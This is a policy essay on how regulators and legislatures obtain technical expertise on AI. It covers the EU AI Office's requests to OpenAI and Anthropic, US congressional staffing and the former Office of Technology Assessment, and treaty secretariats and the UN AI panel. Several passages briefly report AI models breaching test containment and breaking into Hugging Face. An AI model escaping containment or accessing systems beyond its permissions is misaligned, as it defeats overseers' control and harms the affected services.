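On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen did not say which companies received them. She told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they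 monitored use after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the office documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's specialists and the panel had some visible effect here. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, panel members contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Asking for every case was sensible, because a company reveals little if it describes only the incidents it has already published.

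The legal question may be harder than the technical one. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and several lawyers doubt that it covers what happened. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks properly, since the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. The companies can answer that a duty to assess risks does not cancel an explicit exemption for testing. To decide between these arguments, the lawyers will need engineers to establish which models took part, whether they were already on sale, and what the tests were for.

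On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So more than four months after the disclosures, the office has used only the first of its three powers in these cases.

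That is slow compared with the incidents but fairly normal for the Commission. When it gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened its first proceedings within months and imposed no fines in the first year. The team handling those proceedings was larger and included people with years of experience in competition cases. Voss nevertheless complained in the autumn that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, expected the first three to six months (up to 2 February 2027) to set the tone for years.

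More staff would not remove every cause of delay. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The specialists can build a case strong enough to hold up in court, but the commissioners decide whether pursuing it is worth a dispute with the US government.

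The Commission can also settle with a developer that offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, by making those commitments legally binding and declaring that no further action is needed. This would spare an understaffed office a long court case. But the office's engineers would still have to judge whether the commitments were adequate, for example whether a promised new test environment could contain a model that had escaped from the last one, and then check that the company had built it.

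## How legislatures get technical advice

The AI Office can enforce only what legislators wrote. One of its hardest legal problems in 2026 is the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model's release. Legislators vote on hundreds of such clauses, and few can judge a technical one without help. In the US Congress, that help comes mainly from staff. Congress will decide whether most of the leading AI companies face a binding federal law, but the House of Representatives has just over half as many committee staff as it had in 1992.

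### From committee staff to a member's vote

Technical knowledge usually reaches members of Congress through committee staff, who prepare briefings for the committee's members (Irwin 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and adjust it to the member's priorities before the member votes.

Suppose a bill requires companies to report dangerous incidents that involve "deployed" models. A committee specialist warns in one paragraph of a ten-page memo that this wording leaves out models that escape during testing. A member's personal aide, who also covers farming and veterans' affairs, has an hour to cut the memo to half a page. The aide writes that the bill makes companies report incidents and that employers in the district do not object, and the member votes for it without hearing about the gap. The aide has done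 the job properly, but someone who knew how often models had escaped during tests would have kept the warning.

Congress created professional committee staff in 1946 to help it oversee an executive branch that had grown enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War. Committees were supposed to hire these staff on merit, regardless of their politics. The House had 2,233 committee staff of all kinds in 1992, 1,947 in 1994, 1,258 in 1995 and 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026).

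Most of the drop was deliberate. Before the 1994 election, Republican candidates promised to cut committee staff by a third. After they won the House, Speaker Newt Gingrich kept the promise in the rules he introduced on opening day. Lenhart argues that this moved power from the committees to the Speaker's office. Gingrich's cut accounts for about two-thirds of the decline since 1992. The House had already lost 283 committee staff in 1993, under a Democratic majority, and Democrats did not restore the old numbers in the eight years they later controlled the House.

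These totals include clerks, so they do not show how many people with technical knowledge left. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, found that some committees that handle science and technology lost a larger share of their staff than the average committee. Staff learn a subject partly through hearings, and the study found that Congress held 63% fewer of them in 2015–2016 than in 1979–1980.

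### The investigation of digital markets

In 2019 and 2020, a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee investigated competition among Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months it collected 1,287,997 documents from the companies and others, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts, and interviewed more than 240 people, including former employees of the companies. The questions at a hearing in July 2020 were so specific that they caught the chief executives off guard, according to Lenhart, who began working in Congress as a technologist that year and wants it to hire more technologists.

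Ten people who each read 100 documents every working day for 16 months would get through only about a quarter of the 1.3 million documents, so the staff had to know what to look for. Staff on a similar investigation of AI companies could demand the logs of every containment failure, compare them with what the companies had told the public, and question the engineers involved. A committee with one overworked technology aide could probably do little more than send a letter and hold a hearing.

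The investigation had more effect on what Congress knew than on the laws it passed. The Judiciary Committee approved six bills on digital markets in 2021, but the full House never voted on the most far-reaching ones.

### Congress and AI in late 2026

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised a fellowship to work only on AI in his office, starting in January. Irwin reports that until then, apparently no House member had directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Fellows paid by outside organisations had done such work, and every office has someone who handles AI along with several other subjects.

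In June, Moran introduced a bill to make frontier AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, about a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He does not sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he gets less help from their specialists than some of his colleagues do. His one technology-focused committee, on China, cannot amend bills or send them to the House floor.

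Staff have also had limited access to AI tools. Roll Call (2026) reported that in April 2026 House staff could use Anthropic's Claude under certain conditions, while the Senate had approved only products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were still awaiting review. The Senate's Sergeant at Arms, whose office manages its computer security, planned that review for the fiscal year that began in October and had more than 40 other reviews of AI tools in progress (Hemingway, 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). Her caution is understandable, since an agent with access to a senator's files could leak them, but it means Senate aides have been working on laws about agents they could not try out at work.

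Aides already use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, with little oversight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Chatbots probably help a generalist understand a briefing. Using them to write legal text is riskier when the aide cannot tell whether, for example, the definition of a frontier model is right.

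Democrats won the House in November 2026, and because the majority party hires most committee staff, they will choose most of the House's few AI specialists from January 2027. On a committee that gives a third of its 60 staff posts to the minority, Republicans would go from 40 posts to 20. Some experienced Republican specialists will leave just as Congress considers its first serious AI laws, and new committee chairs will be recruiting for several months. Moran's fellow should keep the job, because a change of majority doesn't affect a member's personal staff.

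Lenhart notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who expects to become Speaker, did not include a plan to rebuild the staff in his published priorities. If he keeps the total number of staff the same, the change of majority will mostly replace one party's specialists with the other's.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. In the 1960s, federal research spending was rising quickly, and the committees that oversaw it had to rely on expert witnesses from the agencies that would spend the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes how two representatives, the Democrat Emilio Daddario and the Republican Charles Mosher, spent years building support for an independent source of advice.

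Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The chair alternated between the two chambers. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could propose them after consulting the board. OTA staff then brought together a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, hired contractors for specialised work, and sent the draft to outside reviewers. The final report described the advantages and disadvantages of several options without recommending one.

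In 23 years the OTA produced about 750 publications, from short background papers to full assessments, on subjects as varied as acid rain and the accuracy of lie detectors. Congress limited it to 143 employees for most of its last decade, and official counts of around 200 in the early 1990s probably include contractors. In 1995 it cost $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

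The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) first years went badly. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Some board members had placed their own aides inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes as far as he could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) estimates that the OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust.

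### Why Congress closed it

Republicans ended the OTA's funding in 1995 as part of the same drive to shrink Congress that cut committee staff. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said that the office had done a good job but that other agencies did the same work. An alternative plan would have moved most of the office's analysts to the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year, but negotiators dropped it.

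Critics had complained for years that the OTA was slow, though early critics had complained that it wrote too many short analyses. Its full assessments could take 18 months or more, and a Congress lasts only two years. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. The OTA's defenders replied that its staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote memos during studies, and that some reports stayed useful for decades.

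The charge of bias was more damaging. In 1984 the OTA published a background paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the OTA's usual quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him to stand by it. Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

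Carter seems to have been right. A panel of the American Physical Society was also sceptical about beam weapons in 1987, and the US never built the shield that Reagan had proposed. But the OTA could still have had a political slant. It studied what committee chairs asked for, and Democrats chaired every House committee until January 1995, so its choice of subjects probably leaned towards their interests even when its findings did not. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued more broadly that every technology assessment involves value judgements, such as which harms to count, and that the OTA's claim to be objective hid those judgements.

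On duplication, Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that the alternatives did different work. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually gather experts to agree on what Congress should do, but members of Congress often want to see their options and decide for themselves. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies after the OTA closed, but the number of requests soon returned to about its earlier level.

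The Federation of American Scientists thinks the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed because too few members of Congress used it. Low use explains the OTA's weakness better than the quality of its work does. Ordinary members could not commission studies, so most had little to lose when it closed. Its heaviest users were Democratic committee chairs, who had just lost those positions. But low use does not explain why the OTA closed in 1995 rather than earlier. The closure also required a new majority that had promised voters a smaller Congress.

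### Auditors, librarians and Britain's POST

Two other congressional agencies took over part of the OTA's work. GAO, Congress's auditor, began a trial of technology assessment in 2002 and had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it created a separate science and technology team with 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers individual questions from members and their staff.

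Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) took the OTA as one of its models. Parliamentarians and scientists founded it with donated money in 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for its briefings of about four pages. An adviser writes each one after interviewing researchers, officials and companies, and outside experts check it. POST has published more than 700 of these briefings, which is close to the OTA's total number of publications, though the briefings are far shorter.

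| Body | Main product | Who chooses the subjects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (1972–1995) | Long reports that compared options | Committee chairs, the board and the director | Slow, and used by few members |
| GAO science team | Technology assessments and audits of science programmes | Mainly committees and congressional leaders | Few assessments, at least until 2020 |
| Congressional Research Service | Quick answers, personal advice and reports | Members and their staff, for individual questions | Covers every subject, not only science |
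| POST | Short briefings on new research | A board of parliamentarians and scientists | Too brief for the details of a bill |

POST may have lasted because it costs little and any member can read a four-page briefing before a debate. Politicians also have less reason to fight over it, since a British government with a majority can normally pass its bills whatever the briefing contains. An MP could learn from a POST briefing why evaluators test models for biological risks, but it would rarely have room to compare three definitions of a frontier model.

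The US Congress mainly lacks help using the technical advice that already exists. The American Institute of Physics reported that the National Academy of Public Administration found that congressional staff wanted advice more personal than the Congressional Research Service could give. Staff also wanted a standing list of experts to replace the contact lists each office keeps. The academy recommended expanding the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, and creating a congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit specialists. It did not assess whether to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had declined to do so for over 20 years.

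### The 2026 bill to revive the OTA

On 29 October 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and four Democrats introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, said he trusted his own judgement on energy technology but not on cybersecurity or gene drives (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

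The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities, companies or research groups (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The bill provides no money. If Congress does not pass it by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Similar bills failed in earlier years.

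Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by giving it a budget and appointing a board. The House voted for $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. A new name may still help, because the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* found that conservatives in particular had doubts about the OTA's model and its political history. R Street, a free-market think tank, itself wants Congress to rebuild its technical expertise.

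The two-week deadline deals with the old complaint that the OTA was too slow, but it leaves no time to assemble a panel of opposing experts, write a report and have it reviewed, which is much of what made the OTA trustworthy. The office would produce something closer to a Congressional Research Service memo, which would revive the complaint about duplication. It could avoid this by drawing quick answers from longer studies already under way, as the OTA's staff sometimes did.

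That would take more people than the likely budget allows. The most recent request was again for $6 million, less than a fifth of what the OTA cost in 1995 after adjusting for inflation. If each analyst earned $150,000 and cost the office 1.8 times that, the ratio IFP uses for federal employees, $6 million would pay for 22 analysts and nothing else. If each question took one analyst the full two weeks, they could answer about 570 a year, roughly one for each member of Congress, with no time left for longer studies.

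Staff on leave from industry would bring current knowledge of AI, but they would have the same conflicts of interest as company employees seconded to the executive branch. Most of these experts would also leave soon after members had learned to trust them, because of the one-year limit.

Congress could spend the money on committee staff instead. At the same cost per person, two AI specialists for each of the House's 20 standing committees would cost $10.8 million a year. Unlike most analysts in a separate office, they would be in the room when the committee amended a bill. But they would work for the chair or the senior minority member, and many would lose their jobs when the majority changed. A separate office could more easily keep its knowledge through an election and give both parties the same answer. If Congress will pay for only one, committee specialists seem the better choice for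 the AI bills it is already drafting.

### Whether advice changes votes

More advice may make little difference if members vote with their party anyway, or if their offices use it mainly to back positions they already hold, as Akerlof and colleagues found. Members also hear a lot from companies. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns against corporate influence, reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 357 lobbyists, or 16 for each analyst in a $6 million office.

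The OTA's record is mixed. Congress kept funding research on Reagan's missile shield for years after Ashton Carter's paper for the office cast doubt on it. But in 1983 the OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Trade unions had also wanted the ban, so the OTA's finding may mainly have helped the ban's existing supporters.

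Bills can also stall after good committee work. In 2022 the staff of a House committee helped draft a national privacy bill that members of both parties supported, and the committee approved it 53 to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it offered weaker protection than California's law, and the full House never voted on it. The dispute was about whether a federal law should override a state's, and more technical advice would not have settled it.

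Advice probably affects what a bill contains more than how members vote. Parties have firm positions on whether to regulate an industry, but seldom on how to define an incident or measure computation. They also don't yet have firm positions on every AI question. Moran, a Republican whom Trump endorsed, supports stricter rules than most of his party. The randomised trial with congressional offices also suggests that advice affects the content of bills, since it changed how they referred to research, but it did not test whether members voted differently.

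One of the draft bills that AI companies were circulating in Congress in 2026 would, according to the Federation of American Scientists, let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk but does not require the risk to be imminent. Evaluators often find a dangerous ability months before anyone misuses it, so a court might decide that the risk was not yet imminent and let the company release the model. A member of Congress could vote for the bill with their party, believing in good faith that it would stop dangerous models. An aide who understood model evaluation could notice the problem and ask the committee to delete the word "imminent".

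## International secretariats and scientific panels

Officials in an international secretariat have less freedom than congressional aides to suggest wording, because only states may propose changes to a treaty text, and an official who took sides would lose the other side's trust. They still affect what governments agree to, mostly by doing work that diplomats lack the time or training for. How much they can do depends on the powers and money that member states give them, which differ enormously between the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

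### What the staff of a treaty do

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating in Geneva since 2023 on how to strengthen it. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, decides which text they discuss, and the convention's Implementation Support Unit produces each new version. Its staff show the text on a screen during meetings, put square brackets around disputed words and mark agreed passages in green. They circulated the seventh revision of the draft six days after the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

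In December 2025 the unit's intern edited the text on the screen. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on these meetings, called the intern the "unsung hero of the week" in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The work is clerical, but ministries that had nobody in the room rely on the edited text to know what is still unresolved.

Staff also tend to remember more than diplomats, who change posts every few years. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that started the talks in 2022, left Geneva in August 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said in his farewell that he saw few faces from 2022. A newly arrived diplomat may well ask the secretariat what a phrase meant last time and who objected to it. The answer can influence the negotiation even if the staff member who gives it proposes nothing.

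In larger organisations, staff also draft the budget. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the director-general prepares it, a council of states considers it, and all member states then decide on it, according to the budget decision for 2026–2027 (OPCW, 2025). Staff therefore make the first proposal about how many chemists the organisation needs.

Staff also gain influence by choosing experts. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a roster of experts and laboratories for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (UNODA, 2026) lists the office's recent work, including an assessment of the roster's capabilities and a basic training course. In an investigation, someone would have to assemble a team from the roster quickly, and a team without a veterinary pathologist might miss the evidence in dead animals.

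Secretariats also train scientists. InterAcademy Partnership's *Strengthening Biosecurity* describes a five-day course in Trieste in May 2026 that taught scientists from developing countries to detect pathogens. The support unit ran the course with a research centre and with Norway's backing.

### Four posts and no inspectors

By August 2025, 189 states had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Its support unit started with three posts after a 2006 decision and now has four, according to BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023). The fourth post runs only from 2023 to 2027. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025), which covers a December meeting, names five staff and an intern. That is more staff than posts, so donors probably pay for at least one person.

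The convention's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), or about $11,000 per member state. Britain spends about 42 times as much on its AI Security Institute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the OPCW also have far larger budgets. Their figures in the table are approximate.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Nuclear material (IAEA) |
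|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 regular posts | 500 | 2,500 |
| Annual budget | $2.1 million | €80 million | Over €400 million |
| Inspectors | None | Yes | Yes |
| If members disagree | In practice, one objection blocks a decision | Two-thirds can decide | A majority of the board can decide most matters |
| Technical support | No permanent science body | 25-member advisory board and a network of laboratories | Its own laboratories and a network of others |

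The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a right to inspect. Its members are supposed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and the support unit can help them fill in the forms. The negotiators' October 2025 draft, BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), proposes that the unit also compile "factual information" from the reports. If a laboratory disappeared from a country's report, an official could perhaps compare two years' figures, but would have no right to visit the laboratory and find out why.

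If a state alleges the use of biological weapons, the UN Secretary-General can send a team of experts from UNODA's roster to investigate. Experts practised this in Berlin in September 2022, according to UNODA's yearbook. The arrangement covers only alleged use, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a factory that is suspected of making biological weapons but has not released any.

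The unit receives no UN money and depends on its members' dues. In March 2017, Britain, Russia and the United States warned other members that the unit could pay its staff only until the end of April, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*. Voluntary donations pay for extra work, including a programme that sponsors delegates, but donors can choose what they support. With such uncertain funding, the unit will find it hard to offer specialists a career.

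Each review conference, held about every five years, must also decide whether the unit continues. Since members decide by consensus, a single state could in principle close it. Under the October 2025 draft, the unit would continue "unless decided otherwise", so one objection could prevent its closure. Members would still have to agree on its budget.

### How consensus limits the staff

If each of the 189 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹⁸⁹, or about 15%. The real process is less random, because governments do not decide independently and most never block anything alone, but a text still has to be acceptable to the least willing member.

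The members planned to meet for three days in December 2025, and the agenda included the support unit's annual report. Russia objected to the rules for observers, as it had in the previous two years, and the meeting opened and closed on the same day. Many delegations submitted their statements in writing instead. According to Guthrie, members have not properly discussed the unit's work since 2022.

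The need for consensus also affects what wording staff can keep. In August 2026 negotiators argued over whether a group on scientific cooperation "may", "should" or "will" provide a factual report. The United States and Germany wanted "may", Iran wanted "will", and France suggested leaving all three options open. Such disputes give the official drafting the next version a strong incentive to choose words that don't commit anyone.

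Russia has blocked the most in recent years, but the United States also did so in 2001, when it rejected the result of years of verification talks and the chair could not continue without US support. There is a reasonable case for consensus in arms control, since a verification system that Russia or the United States refused to join would leave out one of the two countries that once ran the largest biological weapons programmes.

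### The talks on a scientific advice mechanism

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to work towards a permanent system of scientific advice. Until now they have mainly reviewed new science at conferences held every five years, which is far too rarely to keep up with gene editing or AI. In December 2025 the United States presented a proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the convention, but diplomats had no scientific body of their own to ask whether it would work.

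The October 2025 draft combines an open meeting with a small expert panel, both older ideas. A Review Group, open to experts from every member state, would meet for four days a year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 of those experts would meet for six days, and temporary groups could take on narrow questions. Experts would serve as individuals for three years at a time, and their role would be only advisory.

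The design copies parts of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. At a meeting UNIDIR organised in August 2026, speakers from several advisory bodies said that recording dissent in a report can be more useful than hiding it. In the negotiations, Russia wanted the words "by consensus" applied to part of the new mechanism, and Germany wanted those words in brackets. Members had already argued in 2025 about what consensus would mean in the mechanism's reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). If every expert on the committee had to agree before it could warn about a new technique, a government could block the warning by nominating one scientist who would follow its instructions.

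A less obvious weakness is that the draft makes the annual meeting of members responsible for managing the mechanism's work, and Russia has reduced that meeting to formalities for three years in a row. The mechanism would also need renewal at the next review conference. So a state that accepted the mechanism in principle could still hold up its work later.

The same draft would increase the support unit's staff from four to seven. One passage assigns the three new posts to all the unit's added duties, including a fund for cooperation between scientists, but another assigns three posts to scientific advice alone. In December 2025 members postponed the staffing decision until they had settled the tasks. Many delegations told Guthrie that their governments were already reluctant to pay more.

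About half of the text was agreed in December 2025, and 93.5% was agreed or nearly so by the end of the August 2026 session. The talks are further from success than these figures suggest, because negotiators leave the hardest wording until last. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) names controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as one of the deepest disputes. Some countries see export restrictions as obstacles to legitimate science, while others see them as protection against weapons programmes.

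The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message to the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process could "implode" and years of work could be lost. Even an agreement would only be a recommendation. A conference of the members would have to adopt it, probably in 2027, and could reopen it.

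### A plutonium sample from North Korea

The IAEA's experience in North Korea shows what inspectors can add. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the separation plant with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste.

Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium. One form of it, plutonium-241, then slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Analysts can use the two as a clock:

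americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

For a sample measured in 1992, the ratio would be about 0.05 if North Korea had separated the plutonium in 1991, 0.10 if in 1990, and 0.16 if in 1989. Plutonium from a single separation should all have the same age. The analysts found signs of several separations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared.

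In February 1993 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board, made up of member states, voted to report the country to the UN Security Council.

The inspectors did not stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear weapon in 2006. But without their samples, governments would have had to choose whether to believe North Korea or American intelligence. The samples gave sceptical governments evidence they could examine, from an organisation to which both North Korea and its opponents had belonged.

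Biologists could not simply copy this method. A small culture can grow into a large one within days, and legitimate laboratories keep many of the same organisms that a weapons programme would use. Some nuclear techniques may still help. UNIDIR describes how VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification, and King's College London adapted the IAEA's method of mapping every route to a weapon. They applied it to imaginary biological programmes and found practical gaps in the annual reports made under the Biological Weapons Convention.

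### When members can vote

The OPCW's members can act over a minority's objections. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the attackers. In 2020 those staff concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin or chlorine in March 2017.

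The vote would have achieved little without money and laboratories. The OPCW (2023) lists special funds for its equipment store, its designated laboratories and the computer systems needed to carry out the 2018 decision. MP-IDSA (2025), an Indian defence research institute, reports that Ukraine has also asked for an OPCW investigation, which may need majority support from members.

The losing side in a vote may not cooperate. The Syrian government at the time refused to let the investigators in, and both it and Russia rejected their findings. Staff could collect evidence and name a culprit, but other governments had to decide how to respond.

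### The UN's panel on AI

In August 2025, according to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give all governments a summary of research on AI's opportunities and dangers. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. States voted on a finished list, so the UN officials who screened the candidates probably had more influence over the panel's membership than most governments did.

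The Assembly appointed the panel's members by vote. The United States could have blocked the appointments if consensus had been required. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel cannot require them or anyone else to provide information, so the vote did not give it access to unreleased models.

Governments also disagreed about who should serve as the panel's secretariat. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that they did not want to give the role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN bodies compete for money and responsibilities, and governments feared self-interested advice, so they turned to a group of UN agencies that work on AI. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the talks well, but from one side's perspective. According to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary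 Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), the secretariat is in practice in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

This matters because the panel's members are spread around the world and meet mostly online. Oweke adds that few of them know how the UN works and that they had to invent their own procedures. Under those conditions, staff who prepare agendas, gather papers and combine drafts can easily influence what gets attention, even if they are supposed to provide only administrative help.

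The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to security and human rights (United Nations, 2026). It warns that policymakers need good evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva the following week, and the first full report is due in 2027.

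Tucker and his co-authors doubt that the panel has shown it is independent. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. In its report, the panel also warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, but then relies heavily on such tests. The critics say that none of this proves undue influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

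The critics' complaints about disclosure are convincing, and the problem would be easy to fix. Their objection to the prominence of catastrophic risk, which they say matches the interests of some well-known members, is less convincing. The break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later in July show that the subject deserved attention. But the critics are right that the panel should explain how it chose its priorities.

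### Three ways to write a scientific assessment

The UN panel resembles two older projects. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the Safety Report, and UK AISI hosts the report's secretariat.

| | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
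|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Every year, with shorter briefs between | About once a year, with shorter updates between | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Authors | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | About 100 experts under one chair | Hundreds of scientists, many nominated by governments |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members, with no formal approval of the text | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Approve the main summary line by line |

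The IPCC's procedure is very slow, and governments can weaken sentences they dislike, but a minister who has approved the summary cannot easily dismiss it later. A six-year cycle would be useless for AI because the report would describe systems that nobody used any more. The UN panel and the Safety Report do without government approval so that they can publish faster. They rely instead on their authors' reputations and on visible methods, so missing declarations of interest harm them more than they would harm a body whose text every government had checked.

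Oweke argues that no other body could replace the UN panel if it failed. This claim seems too strong, since the Safety Report already covers AI's dangers in more depth. But only about 30 countries nominate advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel answers to the whole General Assembly and also covers AI's benefits and inequality, so a government in West Africa, for example, has more reason to regard the panel's report as its own.

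Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel. He is an obvious choice for each post, but a government that compares the three bodies' advice hears from some of the same people, so agreement between the bodies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How people enter, and who cannot

UNODA recruited for the support unit's first three posts in the ordinary UN way, by advertising them and holding a selection process (United Nations, 2007). Most professional UN posts are still filled this way, and they attract applicants from all over the world. The October 2025 draft includes three new posts, which would be the unit's largest single increase in staff since it began if members approve them. With so few posts available, biologists who want to work on the convention will more often do so from a national government, a research institute or a non-profit.

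Younger applicants have two special routes into the UN. The Young Professionals Programme holds examinations for people aged 32 or under from countries that have few UN staff. Under the Junior Professional Officer programme, a government pays the UN to employ a young specialist, usually for two or three years. Most donors pay only for their own citizens, although a few also sponsor people from poorer countries. The experience helps these officers compete for regular posts later.

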